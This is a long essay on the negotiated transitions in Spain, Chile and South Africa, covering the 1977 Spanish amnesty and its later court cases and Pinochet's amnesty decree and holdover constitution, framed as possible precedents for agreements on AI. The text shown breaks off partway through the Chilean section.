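# Negotiated transitions in Spain, Chile and South Africa that left unjust power and property in place, and their value as precedents for AI agreements

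## What a negotiated transition takes as given

In a negotiated transition, the people in power and their opponents agree on the terms of a change of regime. The best-known cases include Spain after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco in 1975, Chile at the end of Augusto Pinochet's military government and South Africa at the end of apartheid. In each country, a regime that had ruled by force or exclusion gave way to an elected government, but the old order kept much of its power, wealth and legal protection.

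The opposition in each country could insist on justice, which meant trying torturers, dismissing the officials who had served them and recovering what the regime had taken. That risked a coup or continued fighting by the armed forces. The alternative was to accept much of the old order in return for elections, and most opposition leaders did so. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) may involve a similar choice, since the states and companies now ahead are unlikely to sign anything that would end their lead. The three transitions are therefore an obvious place to look for a precedent.

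### Pacts and the people who make them

Negotiated transitions start from stalemate, according to the political scientist Terry Karl in *Getting to Democracy* (1991). The parties Karl describes originally want to restore the dictatorship, protect their property or make a revolution. Each finds that it lacks the strength to do so, and settles for a system in which the loser of one round may win a later one. The parties enter negotiations with whatever wealth, arms and following the old regime left them, and some matters are closed to discussion from the start.

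Negotiated transitions often produce a pact, an agreement among a limited set of leaders that guarantees each side's most important interests during the change. In *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, Iakovlev defines a pacted transition by negotiated agreements between elites in power and elites in opposition, which set rules and rest on mutual guarantees of "vital interests". Without such guarantees, a general or a landowner who may lose everything in an election has little reason to allow one, so some of the outcome has to be fixed beforehand. In Venezuela, the competing parties agreed before the vote to carry out much the same economic programme, whoever won. Karl saw "something inherently undemocratic" in such arrangements, because they take certain issues away from the voters.

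Chile fits the definition less well than the other two. Iakovlev's list of 45 attempts at a pacted transition since 1974 includes Spain's and South Africa's but not Chile's. He counts only talks that the rulers opened in a major political crisis, with both sides in the same room. Pinochet's government had written the rules for its own departure years earlier, and the opposition negotiated late, over amendments to those rules. Chile lies somewhere between a pact and what Karl calls imposition, where those in power design the new rules and have force behind them. The opposition agreed to compete and then govern under the regime's rules, so Chile still helps show what people may accept for the sake of elections, though it is weaker evidence about what they can get by bargaining.

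Both sides in these talks were divided. Within a regime, hardliners want to keep power by force, while reformers (usually called soft-liners in the scholarly literature) are willing to open up the system with conditions. Reformers are not necessarily democrats. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, in a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, traced their change of mind to a growing awareness that the regime would soon need some form of electoral legitimation. The opposition is divided between moderates, who will talk to the regime, and maximalists, who will not, a distinction that Mainwaring (1989) takes from O'Donnell in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*. An early paper on the subject, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, describes hardliners and maximalists as insensitive to risk, and reformers and moderates as averse to it. If that is right,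 the people who reach a bargain are the ones on each side who most fear its failure, and the terms they agree on will reflect their fear as well as the actual danger.

Mainwaring observed that reformers within a regime try to strengthen their bargaining position by pointing to the danger from the hardliners behind them. An opposition leader judging the risk of a coup therefore got some of his information from people who benefited if he thought one was likely.

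Amnesty, or immunity from prosecution for past acts, was among the most contested guarantees. A blanket amnesty covers a whole class of acts unconditionally, while a conditional amnesty covers only individuals who meet a requirement, such as fully disclosing what they did. A self-amnesty, which a regime grants to its own agents, is usually also a blanket one, since a government has little reason to attach conditions when it forgives itself.

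### Two meanings of "baseline"

A baseline is the state of affairs against which people measure gains, losses and harms. In a robbery, the standard philosophical example of coercion, the baseline is the victim's situation before the gunman approaches. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes how most recent theories compare that situation with the one after the threat. In arguments about transitions, people use the word in two senses, which are important to distinguish.

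The baseline can mean the disagreement point, which is what each side expects if bargaining fails. Bargaining theorists call this the "no agreement position", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is a prediction, so it can be mistaken, and it shifts when a regiment changes sides or a foreign bank stops lending. The baseline can also mean a moral standard that determines who would be wronged by a change and who would only lose by it. Political events such as a coup or a successful election cannot show whether that standard is correct.

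A farmer might hold a thousand hectares because soldiers drove the previous occupants off the land a generation ago and the state then registered the title in his family's name. An opposition about to negotiate its entry into government has to decide what to do about him.

The landowner can resist a settlement. He can stop planting, send his money abroad, pay for a militia or call a cousin in the officer corps. Suppose he expects to come out of such a fight with the equivalent of six hundred hectares. He will then refuse any settlement that leaves him with less, and may well accept one that leaves him with a little more. That figure depends on his money and connections, so it would be the same if his family had bought every hectare honestly.

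He may also have a claim. If his title never gave him a right against the people the soldiers removed, returning the land takes nothing that was his, and the removed family has gone without its due for every year of its absence. Even then, he may have been born on the farm, improved it and borrowed against it in good faith. Unlike having a cousin in the officer corps, these are reasons in his favor, and the other family can answer them with reasons of its own.

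Suppose the negotiators let the landowner keep the farm. They may write the same clause whether they do so because he could resist losing it or because it is rightfully his, but the reason affects what a later parliament may do. If the reason was his power to resist, it weakens as that power does, and parliament can reconsider the matter, though it may still owe him something for breaking a promise. If the farm was rightfully his, every later reform injures him and he is due full compensation. A concession made because of his power can come to be defended as his right without anyone having argued for the change.

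Philosophers who derive justice from an imagined contract disagree about this same step. James Buchanan, an economist, took as the starting position the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, roughly what each person can get and hold without any agreement. John Harsanyi, a game theorist, took the threat point. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both. He argues that the starting position must exclude every advantage a person has gained by making others worse off, a condition he calls the proviso. *Gauthier and Nozick on Property* explains his reason: a bargain measured from a coercive position lets a predator keep benefiting after he has stopped preying, and encourages others to start preying before talks begin. The same article cautions that although people may well refuse to bargain from a coercive baseline, it does not follow that they would all accept the particular distribution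 Gauthier puts in its place. Likewise, showing that the farmer's title is a bad standard does not settle how much of the land each person should get.

On Gauthier's theory, a pact cannot make its own results just. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints* that Gauthier treats rights as the basis of an agreement, not as something to be negotiated, and expects an impartial outcome only where the initial position was impartial too. In a transition, however, the parties negotiate over who will have which rights, and they do so from positions that the old regime created. An opposition leader could accept Gauthier's argument and still sign, because a leader who faces an army has to consider what will happen if he refuses, as well as whether the terms are fair. But he could not then claim that signing made the terms fair.

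### What the old order can keep

Karl divided the agreements underlying a pact by subject: relations between soldiers and civilians, including amnesty; the rules of political competition; property and labour; and religious or ethnic divisions. To judge the bargains, it is more useful to ask what the old order kept. It can keep four things, which change differently over time.

The burden of immunity for past crimes falls on identifiable people, the victims and their families, and time favours the perpetrators because witnesses die. Continued office means that the old regime's judges, police, civil servants and commanders keep their posts. Its effect diminishes as they retire, unless they choose their successors. Continued office particularly appeals to soldiers. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, Linz and Stepan write that the officer corps of a military regime regards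 itself as a permanent part of the state, with interests that outlast any one government. They consider this potentially favourable to a transition. Officers who see the army this way can give up the presidency as long as they keep the army.

Constitutional veto powers let a minority block what an elected majority wants. They can take the form of reserved seats, very high voting thresholds, or a holdover constitution, written under the old regime and still in force under the new democracy. Unlike the other concessions, vetoes can protect every concession, including the vetoes themselves, from repeal.

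Letting owners keep their property is a concession that can grow, because property earns a return and passes to heirs. Owners don't always need a clause to protect it, since they keep it by default if the agreement doesn't mention property. Mainwaring argued that capitalists in a new democracy also have some veto power whatever the constitution says, because they can withdraw investment and speculate against the currency, and a young democracy would struggle to survive the resulting slump.

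The table shows what each settlement conceded under these headings. A sunset clause ends a concession on a set date.

| | Spain | Chile | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1975–78 | 1988–90 | 1990–96 |
| Old order | Reformers from Franco's regime | Pinochet's military government and allied parties | National Party government |
| Opposition | Socialists, Communists, regional nationalists | Centre-left coalition (Concertación) | African National Congress |
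| Immunity | Blanket amnesty | Self-amnesty left in force | Conditional amnesty |
| Office | Officials, judges and officers stayed | Pinochet stayed as army commander | Shared cabinet under a sunset clause; civil servants stayed |
| Vetoes | None reserved to the old regime | Holdover constitution | Agreed principles binding the final constitution |
| Property | Left in place | Left in place, with constitutional protection | Constitutional protection |

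### What the evidence has to settle

Anyone who defends these concessions as necessary for peace has to show that the regime would not have allowed elections for less, which is a claim about something that did not happen. Contemporaries found this hard to judge. Di Palma (1990), in *To Craft Democracies*, recalls that for two years after Franco's death the experts on Spain wavered between withholding judgement and gloomy forecasts. The country's growing prosperity and European habits gave reason to expect success, but the old regime was still in place and had carefully arranged its succession. Di Palma concludes that the scholars had overlooked what political actors could do, and that the *reforma pactada*, a negotiated reform between democratic forces and interests from the old regime, played a crucial part in the transition's success. That success does not show that every term of the bargain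 was needed. Still, Mainwaring could find no recent transition in which the rulers had lost all influence over events. Even Argentina's officers, humiliated in the Falklands war of 1982, managed to protect some of their interests. Some concession was probably unavoidable almost anywhere, but how much has to be judged from each country's record.

It also matters whether a later government could undo what the negotiators had conceded. A constraint that lapses after the first election or two is a much smaller concession than one that lasts for a generation. Linz and Stepan allow that a pact may include undemocratic restrictions for a short period around the first free vote, but they warn that even a power-sharing pact that begins with no undemocratic terms can shut new groups out of politics if it is kept too long. Karl had a broader fear, which she called "freezing", that the guarantees that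 persuade the powerful to permit a transition may later prevent the new democracy from dealing with inequality. She thought such democracies would prove the weakest and least durable. Her forecast dates from 1991 and can now be checked against more than thirty years of history in Spain, Chile and South Africa.

The people who sign a pact are seldom the ones who suffer from its terms, and in these cases few groups took part in the talks. Iakovlev records established opposition parties in the Spanish and South African talks, but neither a trade union nor the Catholic Church. A widow may decide not to pursue her husband's killer, but that does not settle whether a party leader may decide it for her. If she later stays silent, it may be because she consents, because she is afraid or because she has nowhere to take a complaint. Votes are nearly as hard to interpret, since a citizen who supports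 the party that made the bargain may approve of its terms or may only prefer that party to the one that used to rule.

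## Spain: the 1977 amnesty and what became of it

Francisco Franco died on 20 November 1975, but his institutions remained in place. Juan Carlos, whom he had named as successor in 1969, became king two days later. Franco's parliament, the Cortes, continued to sit, as did the Public Order Court, which tried political dissidents. Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years later without having purged the army, the police or the judiciary.

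### From the dictator's death to the constitution

In July 1976 the king chose as prime minister Adolfo Suárez, who had run the regime's single party. Suárez drafted a short Law for Political Reform, which created an elected parliament of two chambers, and submitted it to Franco's Cortes. On 18 November the Cortes voted by 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, to approve the law and so abolish itself. The opposition had wanted a provisional government and a clean break with the dictatorship, so it asked voters to boycott the referendum on the law on 15 December. Most voted anyway, and 94 per cent of them approved it. From then on the opposition negotiated within a process that the regime's reformers had begun.

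Suárez legalised the Communist Party in April 1977, despite the army's open disapproval. Within a week the Communists accepted the monarchy and the red and yellow flag, which many of them associated with Franco. At the election of 15 June, Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), took 165 of the 350 seats in the lower house on 34 per cent of the vote. The Socialists won 118, the Communists 20, and Alianza Popular, a party led by Franco's former ministers, 16. The government had written the electoral rules, which gave every province a minimum number of seats and so favoured the rural areas where UCD was strong. The king also appointed 41 senators. He lost that power under the new constitution, but the province is still the electoral district.

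The parties turned to the economy in October, when inflation was about 26 per cent. In the Moncloa Pacts, the left agreed to limit pay rises to roughly the inflation forecast for the following year, which was lower than past inflation. In return the government promised a progressive income tax, a tax on wealth, better unemployment benefits and wider civil liberties. Inflation fell to around 16 per cent by the end of 1978. Wealth became taxable from then on, but the pacts did not address fortunes made through the regime's favour. Later parliaments returned or paid for some of what Franco had confiscated from trade unions (from 1986) and political parties (from 1998), but created no comparable scheme for private families.

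The constitution, which voters approved in December 1978, completed the exchange. The left gave up on restoring the republic and purging the state, and got legal parties and unions, a bill of rights and a parliament that could govern. Basque and Catalan nationalists got a route to self-government within a Spain that the constitution declares indivisible. The regime's reformers gave up their monopoly of power but kept the king, whose powers became largely ceremonial, and the right to compete for office. Officers, policemen and judges kept their careers, and parliament had already granted immunity in the 1977 amnesty.

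### What the Amnesty Law covered

The opposition itself demanded an amnesty. Catalan demonstrators marched in 1976 for "liberty, amnesty and a statute of autonomy", and Basque towns held repeated strikes and rallies for their prisoners. A decree of July 1976 released many political detainees but excluded those whose acts had endangered or harmed people. A further decree in March 1977 still left some of them in prison, many of them Basque militants. In July 1977 the Communists proposed an amnesty in their first bill in the new parliament, and every parliamentary group except Alianza Popular eventually sponsored the joint text.

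Article 1 of *Ley 46/1977, de 15 de octubre, de Amnistía* (BOE, 1977) grants amnesty for politically motivated offences, on conditions that in effect grow stricter as Spain becomes more democratic. Offences committed before 15 December 1976, the day of the referendum, qualify "whatever their result", which includes killings. Offences committed between then and the election of 15 June 1977 qualify only if the offender also aimed to restore public liberties or to claim autonomy for one of Spain's peoples. Offences committed after the election, up to 6 October, must meet the same condition and must not have involved serious violence against people.

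Other articles undid the dictatorship's penalties. Judges had to order the immediate release of prisoners who qualified. Dismissed workers recovered their rights, and expelled civil servants returned to their posts with their seniority but without back pay. The law gave soldiers less, which shows the army's power. An officer expelled for a political offence got a pension but not his commission. This rule excluded both the surviving officers of the Republic that Franco had overthrown and members of the Democratic Military Union, a clandestine group whose leaders the regime had court-martialled in 1976. Union members could not apply to return until 1986.

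Two clauses of Article 2 protect the dictatorship's own officials. Clause (e) covers offences that authorities, officials and police may have committed while investigating or prosecuting the acts that the law forgives. Clause (f) covers offences by officials and police "against the exercise of the rights of persons". Officials did not have to confess, identify a victim or even apply by name under either clause, so this was a blanket amnesty. Both clauses were in the original text, which the BOE (1977) printed that October. Political prisoners had been arrested, tried and often jailed for years before the state forgave them, but most of the policemen who had interrogated them had never been charged, so for them the amnesty prevented a trial from starting.

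The lower house passed the bill on 14 October 1977 by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions, mainly from Alianza Popular, and one spoiled ballot. Marcelino Camacho, a union leader who had spent years in Franco's prisons, spoke for the Communists and said that they had buried their dead and their grudges. Xabier Arzalluz of the Basque Nationalist Party called the law a forgetting by everyone for everyone. Both men understood that the amnesty covered the regime's agents as well as its opponents, although the crowds who had marched for it wanted prisoners freed and had not asked for police immunity.

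### The pact of forgetting

The "pact of forgetting" was separate from the Amnesty Law, though people often treat them as the same thing. The pact was an informal understanding among party leaders that they would not use the civil war of 1936–39 or the dictatorship against each other. It had no text or signatories and forbade nothing. Historians went on publishing about the repression, and some families began opening graves on their own in the late 1970s. The historian Santos Juliá objected to the name because, he argued, Spaniards remembered the war well and had decided to keep it out of politics.

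The law ended criminal liability for certain acts. Governments could still have set up a truth commission, begun an official search for the dead or removed a known torturer from the police, but for decades they did none of these things. Their inaction was part of the pact, which a government could abandon whenever it chose if it accepted the political consequences. The legal immunity was much harder to withdraw, because the 1978 constitution forbids retroactive penalties and simply repealing the amnesty would probably not have revived the liability it had extinguished.

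The pact began to weaken around 2000, when relatives of people shot in the civil war organised exhumations, and parliament passed a first memory law in 2007. The law declared the verdicts of Franco's political courts illegitimate without annulling them, and offered public help in locating graves, but it left the amnesty intact. The legal scholar Chinchón Álvarez (2025), in *El derecho a la justicia en España*, recalls how the Socialist deputy prime minister of the day defended that limit. She treated the transition's success as a reason not to revisit its terms, telling parliament that transitional justice, meaning trials, truth-seeking and reparation after a change of regime, did not apply to Spain, which had completed its transition "in exemplary fashion and successfully" thirty years before.

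### Garzón and the Supreme Court

Relatives' associations had meanwhile gone to the National Court in Madrid, where Baltasar Garzón was an investigating judge. He was famous for having Augusto Pinochet arrested in London in 1998. On 16 October 2008 he accepted jurisdiction over forced disappearances during the war and the dictatorship, treated them as crimes against humanity and provisionally counted 114,266 victims. Within two months the court's full criminal chamber ruled that the National Court lacked jurisdiction, and the cases went to local courts.

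The local courts closed nearly all of them. Chinchón Álvarez quotes a provincial court in Soria, which in 2009 found that the time limits for prosecution had passed, that the 1977 law covered the acts and that those responsible must be dead. The court advised the complainant to try the administrative authorities.

Garzón became a defendant after far-right groups accused him of knowingly issuing an unjust ruling. The Supreme Court acquitted him on 27 February 2012 but rejected almost all of his legal reasoning. (He had lost his post earlier that month when he was convicted in an unrelated case over illegal wiretaps.) The court also described the transition as the will of the Spanish people, expressed in a law, and concluded that no judge could question its legitimacy. Lower courts then relied on the ruling to dismiss the cases that reached them, in one instance with a legal argument of little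 more than five lines. In 2021 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, found Garzón's interpretation at least "plausible".

### Three locks on the same door

In September 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a case brought by Gerardo Iglesias, a former Communist leader who accused a policeman of torturing him in 1964, 1967 and 1974. *Of Justice and Justice* (Rueda Rodríguez-Vila, 2021) lists the court's three grounds, which were that criminal law cannot apply retroactively, that the time limit for prosecution had passed, and that the amnesty would have covered the acts in any case.

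Even a full repeal of the amnesty would leave two obstacles to prosecution. Beating a prisoner was an ordinary offence in 1974, but the time limit for prosecuting it expired long ago. International law sets no time limit for crimes against humanity, so a complaint can avoid the limit if the beating counts as one. But Spain added that crime to its penal code only in October 2004, and the court refused to rely on customary international law for earlier acts. The amnesty helped create the first obstacle by keeping cases out of court while there was still time to prosecute them.

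Critics reply that Spain had already accepted a relevant duty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees victims an effective remedy, bound the country from 27 July 1977, eleven weeks before the amnesty. This is a serious argument, but the timing also supports the court. The Human Rights Committee's statement that amnesties for torture are generally incompatible with the Covenant dates from 1992, and few deputies in 1977 would have read the treaty that way. Non-retroactivity also protects defendants from later majorities, and democrats would want to keep that protection whoever was on trial.

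Parliament tried to change the legal position with the Democratic Memory Law (Law 20/2022) of October 2022. Article 2.3 requires courts to interpret every Spanish law, expressly including the 1977 amnesty, in line with international law, under which torture and crimes against humanity can be prosecuted at any time and cannot be amnestied. The law also created a special prosecutor for human rights and democratic memory and guaranteed a "right to investigation", but it did not repeal the amnesty. Chinchón Álvarez reports that some criminal lawyers predicted at once that the law would raise hopes that judges would have to disappoint.

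They were largely right. In June 2024 the Constitutional Court refused to hear Francisco Ventura Losada's complaint about torture in Valencia in 1967, and held that the 2022 law did not alter its 2021 doctrine. The judges reasoned that an ordinary statute could not make international criminal law a source of Spanish criminal law for acts committed decades earlier. They also ruled out even a criminal investigation where liability had lapsed. Judge Ramón Sáez Valcárcel dissented, arguing that parliament had deliberately widened victims' rights and that the court owed an elected legislature enough deference to hear the case before deciding. His argument is a problem for anyone who defends the amnesty because an elected parliament passed it, since an elected parliament also passed the 2022 law.

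The ruling immediately affected a case in Madrid. Julio Pacheco Yepes, a former printer, had accused four policemen of torturing him in 1975, and in May 2023 a court accepted his complaint. He became the first victim of torture under Franco to testify about it before a Spanish judge. On 31 July 2024 the same court closed the case, citing the statute of limitations and the amnesty, according to *Spanish court shelves landmark Franco-era torture case*.

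By February 2025 victims and local authorities had filed more than 115 criminal complaints across Spain, according to a group that supports a parallel case in Argentina. They alleged torture, disappearances, stolen babies and other crimes, and courts had refused almost all of them. More than a dozen were filed after the 2022 law. Judges have admitted some of these, although Vicente, in *A Missed Opportunity to Redress Franco's Victims of Torture*, writes for the legal charity REDRESS that they have dismissed every one. Besides Pacheco's case, Chinchón Álvarez lists complaints admitted in Paterna, Elda and Madrid in 2024 and early 2025. The Elda judge summoned Rodolfo Martín Villa, Suárez's interior minister, as a suspect. The Paterna judge cancelled a complainant's testimony the day before she was due to give it. At least one case is still open in Madrid. In June 2026 Carlos Serrano confirmed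 his account of torture before a judge there, at a hearing where one of the alleged torturers also appeared, according to Público's *Somos memoria viva* (2026). None of these complaints has led to a conviction.

### Vallejo's case and the international route

Carles Vallejo, a trade unionist, was 20 when the political police arrested him in Barcelona in December 1970. According to Ara's *Historical memory*, officers at the Via Laietana police headquarters tied his hands under his legs and punched and kicked him. He says the torture lasted twenty days. In November 2022 he filed the first criminal complaint under the Democratic Memory Law, naming six officers.

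The prosecutor in Barcelona at first opposed the complaint, as prosecutors had always done. After the new special prosecutor intervened in September 2023, the office supported it, which *Spain court rejects probe into Franco-era torture claim* describes as an unusual move. The investigating court still rejected the complaint the following month. The provincial court upheld that decision in February 2025, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal.

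Vallejo applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in September 2025. The court does not normally examine events from before a state joined the European Convention, which Spain ratified in 1979, and in 2012 it rejected an application over a disappearance in the civil war. *A New Legal Question for Strasbourg*, by Olivella and Echeverria Gutierrez, explains how Vallejo's lawyers tried to get past this. They complained about the recent conduct of Spain's courts, which had refused to use a remedy Spain created in 2022 and had not first determined whether the torture was a crime against humanity. They also invoked exceptions for older events that have a "genuine connection" with a state's later duties or that offend the Convention's basic values, and noted that the torture took place less than ten years before ratification.

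The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the application without considering the merits, according to Irídia, the Barcelona human rights organisation behind the case, whose account appears in El Periódico's *Llega por primera vez a la ONU una demanda por torturas* (24 March 2026). The dismissal leaves the Spanish decisions in force, but it is not a ruling that the amnesty is compatible with the Convention.

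Irídia has taken another complaint to the United Nations Committee against Torture, on behalf of Maribel and Pepus Ferrándiz, twins whom the police held incommunicado at Via Laietana for 32 days in 1971, when they were 17. The committee can find that Spain has violated the torture convention, but it cannot reopen a Spanish case. In Spain, prosecutors have begun collecting evidence without waiting for a judge. In December 2025 they took Vallejo and the twins, as witnesses, back into the building, which is still a working police station. Maribel Ferrándiz called the visit a step against impunity, according to El País' *Tres represaliados del franquismo, tras visitar la comisaría donde los torturaron* (2026).

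The prosecutors' inquiry also includes a complaint about torture that the amnesty cannot cover. Blanca Serra, a Catalan independence activist, alleges that police tortured her and her late sister Eva on four occasions between 1977 and 1982, some of them after the amnesty. Her lawyers fear that judges will apply the statute of limitations instead, according to Catalan News' *1977 post-dictatorship amnesty law still blocking legal cases of Franco-era torture* (2025). If her account is true, leaving the police unpurged not only let past crimes go unpunished but also exposed new people to the same treatment under an elected government.

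### A democratic demand or a law of impunity

Defenders of the amnesty point out that a freely elected parliament passed it on the initiative of parties the dictatorship had persecuted, and that deputies who had been in the dictatorship's prisons voted for it. Pinochet's government, by contrast, forgave its own agents by decree. Spain's law also freed members of the opposition who had killed people. Parliament still treated the law as a respectable precedent in 2024, when it granted an amnesty to Catalan separatists and the preamble named the 1977 law as the most important of Spain's earlier amnesties (BOE, 2024). In June 2025 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the Catalan amnesty and found no general ban on amnesties in the constitution (FRA, *Spain / Constitutional Court / Sentencia 137/2025*), but its ruling did not concern torture.

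The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) judges the law more by its results than by its origins. Its *Fifty Years After Franco's Death, Spain Must End Impunity* (2025) describes impunity as "total" and calls for repeal, as the Human Rights Committee did in 2015. Critics can accept that the law began as a democratic demand. *The Spanish Amnesty Law of 1977 in Comparative Perspective* (2012), subtitled "From a Law for Democracy to a Law for Impunity", attributes Spain's continued adherence to the amnesty to a very conservative judiciary, the absence of strong public demand for accountability, and weak political will in the government and most of parliament.

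The defenders are right about how the law came about, which sets it apart from a self-amnesty. But their argument is strongest for the release of prisoners, which was largely complete within months. The police clauses, (e) and (f), have lasted for almost half a century, and fear of the army explains their survival less and less well after the failed coup of 1981. The Socialists won an absolute majority in 1982 and governed until 1996. In January 1984 parliament amended the Amnesty Law to remove the time limit on claims by people whose rights the law had restored, but it left the police clauses unchanged.

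## Chile: democracy under the dictatorship's constitution

Chile's opposition inherited both an amnesty and a constitution from Pinochet, who had taken power in a coup on 11 September 1973, whereas Spain's opposition had helped write the amnesty law that later protected Franco's policemen. By the time Chile's democratic parties could negotiate, Pinochet's government had decided when Chileans would vote, who could dismiss a general and how large a majority it would take to change the rules.

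### The amnesty decree and the 1980 Constitution

Decree Law 2191 of April 1978 granted amnesty for crimes committed during the state of siege between 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978. It excluded anyone already on trial or convicted, but a second article covered people whom military courts had sentenced since the coup. Several hundred political prisoners went free as a result, according to Amnesty International's *Legal Brief on the Incompatibility of Chilean Decree Law N 2191* (2001). The Junta de Gobierno, the council of commanders that ruled by decree, used the preamble to call for iron national unity behind the new institutions it was planning.

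The decree grants amnesty for all crimes except those it lists, which include robbery, rape, fraud, arson, smuggling, drug trafficking, abducting minors and drunk driving. In *Decreto Ley No 2.191, de 1978 sobre Amnistía*, the criminal lawyer Guzmán (1991) worked out that this left homicide, assault, kidnapping, arbitrary detention and torture covered. He concluded that nearly everyone who could have committed these crimes without being on trial by 1978 was a security agent whom the regime had shielded from prosecution, so the decree was a self-pardon in the form of a general law.

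The decree excluded the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976 along with his colleague Ronni Moffitt. The United States was investigating the case. The exclusion eventually allowed Chilean courts to convict Manuel Contreras, who had run Pinochet's secret police. In 1995 the government opened a special prison for military convicts at Punta Peuco, north of Santiago, to hold him.

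Voters approved the constitution in a 1980 plebiscite held without electoral registers and under a state of emergency. It gave Pinochet eight more years as president from March 1981. The commanders would then name a single candidate for the next eight years, and voters would say yes or no. The constitution also banned parties with Marxist doctrines and charged the armed forces with guaranteeing the institutional order.

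Opposition leaders at first refused to recognise the constitution. In 1984 the Christian Democrat Patricio Aylwin proposed leaving the question of its legitimacy aside. He said that neither he nor Pinochet could expect the other to give way on that question, but he was willing to accept as a fact that the constitution was in force. His proposal clearly shows how a politician can bargain from an unjust starting point without endorsing it.

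### The plebiscite and the reforms of 1989

On 5 October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters rejected Pinochet, the commanders' candidate. Under his own constitution he then had to call an open presidential election for the following year, but could remain in office until March 1990. The coming election gave the opposition some leverage, since it was likely to win and the regime's supporters preferred to agree on changes beforehand. Pinochet also had another seventeen months to pass laws.

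The opposition coalition, the Concertación, discussed amendments with the moderate right and the interior minister. But the outgoing government decided what to put to the voters. According to *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (2007), by Heiss and Navia, the opposition "could accept or reject, but not modify" its proposals. On 30 July 1989, 85.7 per cent of voters approved the package of 54 changes. Critics on the far left wanted a complete break with the regime, while those on the far right hoped a confrontation would bring the army back, according to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*.

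The changes lifted the ban on Marxist parties and raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, which reduced the influence of the appointed ones. Another amendment, little noticed at the time, obliged the state to respect the rights in treaties Chile had ratified, which gave lawyers an argument against the amnesty. In return, the reforms made the armed forces more independent of civilians than the 1980 text had intended. Heiss and Navia judge that the dictatorship gained more from the bargain than the incoming democrats did. *For a Few Senators More* (Uggla 2018) similarly finds that the reforms removed some of the most blatantly authoritarian clauses but kept the institutions that would constrain the new democracy.

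### The protections that survived

Aylwin won the presidency in December 1989 and took office the following March. These were the main limits on what he and his successors could do:

| Protection | How it worked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators | Nine seats filled by the security council, the Supreme Court and the president; former presidents who had served six years sat for life | Congress abolished all of them in 2005 |
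| Two-seat electoral system | The second-placed list could win half the seats with about a third of the vote | Congress replaced it in 2015 |
| Army command | Pinochet stayed as commander until March 1998; no president could dismiss a commander without the security council's consent | Congress restored the president's power in 2005 |
| National Security Council | Military commanders held half the seats; it chose four senators and two of the seven constitutional judges | Congress made it purely advisory in 2005 |
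| Copper revenue | The armed forces received 10 per cent of the state copper company's export sales for weapons | Congress repealed the law in 2019 |

Under the electoral system, every district elected two members, and each party or coalition ran a list of two candidates. The leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the second-place list. Otherwise the top two lists won one seat each.

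Suppose 100,000 people vote in a two-seat district with two lists, and the votes divide 66,000 to 34,000. The leading list has less than twice the other's votes, so each list gets one seat. A list that won 34 per cent in every district would therefore hold half of the chamber. If a thousand voters switched to the leading list, the division would be 67,000 to 33,000, and the leading list would take both seats because it had more than twice the other's votes.

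In western Santiago in 1989, the Concertación's two candidates for the Senate won about 31 per cent each, and the right's two won 17 and 15 per cent. Each side took one seat because the Concertación's combined 62 per cent was less than twice the right's 32.5 per cent. The Concertación's Ricardo Lagos, a Socialist, lost to one of the main drafters of the 1980 Constitution, who had won little more than half as many votes.

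The national result was less lopsided, because the Concertación did double the right's vote in some districts. The right's main list won about 34 per cent of the vote for the lower house and 40 per cent of the seats. In the Senate the Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the nine appointed senators left it with 22 out of 47, too few to pass even an ordinary law without help from the other side. Ríos Álvarez points out in *La reforma de 2005 a la Constitución chilena* that the unelected senators, who favoured the military regime, needed only a small share of the elected ones to block a constitutional amendment. An amendment that required three-fifths of the Senate needed 29 votes, seven more than the Concertación had.

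### Justice "as far as possible"

The Concertación had promised in its election programme to repeal the amnesty. Its 22 senators were too few to do so, and Aylwin stopped trying. He promised instead to seek the whole truth, and justice "as far as possible" (*en la medida de lo posible*). Supporters thought he was being honest about what an elected president could do while Pinochet still commanded the army. To many relatives of the dead, it sounded as though he had let the army decide how much justice they would get.

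In April 1990 Aylwin appointed a commission to document deaths and disappearances. Its chair was Raúl Rettig, a former senator, and its members included conservatives. The Rettig commission could not compel witnesses or name perpetrators, and its mandate excluded survivors of torture. Its report of February 1991 identified 2,279 people who had died or disappeared, most of them at the hands of state agents. Aylwin presented the report on television and asked the families for forgiveness on behalf of the state. *Ley N° 19.123* (Diario Oficial, 1992), passed by Congress, created a reparations corporation to carry out the commission's recommendations and introduced a pension for relatives. Further investigation raised the official count to 3,197.

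The army showed twice that it could still threaten the government. In December 1990 Pinochet confined his troops to barracks on alert, and in May 1993 soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. Officers had complained about human rights cases, but both incidents also followed inquiries into cheques that the army had paid to Pinochet's son, and Pinochet was partly protecting his family's money.

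### Disappearance as a continuing kidnapping

Aylwin asked the courts to investigate each case before applying the amnesty, so that families would at least learn what had happened. The Supreme Court had taken much the same view in 1979, but from 1985 it let judges close cases before establishing the facts. In 1986 it closed an investigation in which Judge Carlos Cerda had charged 38 members of the armed forces and two civilians over ten disappearances. The court suspended him twice for resisting the closure, the second time in 1991. Military courts closed cases in bulk, about a hundred in 1989 alone, according to Amnesty International.

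Human rights lawyers had meanwhile found a possible gap in the decree. Under Chilean law a kidnapping continues until the victim is found, alive or dead. If soldiers had seized someone in 1974 and nobody had seen the person since, the crime had not ended by 10 March 1978, so an amnesty for acts up to that date could not cover all of it.

The Santiago Appeals Court accepted this argument in October 1994 in the case of Bárbara Uribe and Edwin van Yurick, who had disappeared twenty years earlier. The Supreme Court overruled it a year later. It agreed that kidnapping was a continuing crime but thought it very unlikely that the accused, Osvaldo Romo, had gone on committing it for years. That was probably true, because, as everyone in the courtroom knew, Romo's victims were almost certainly dead.

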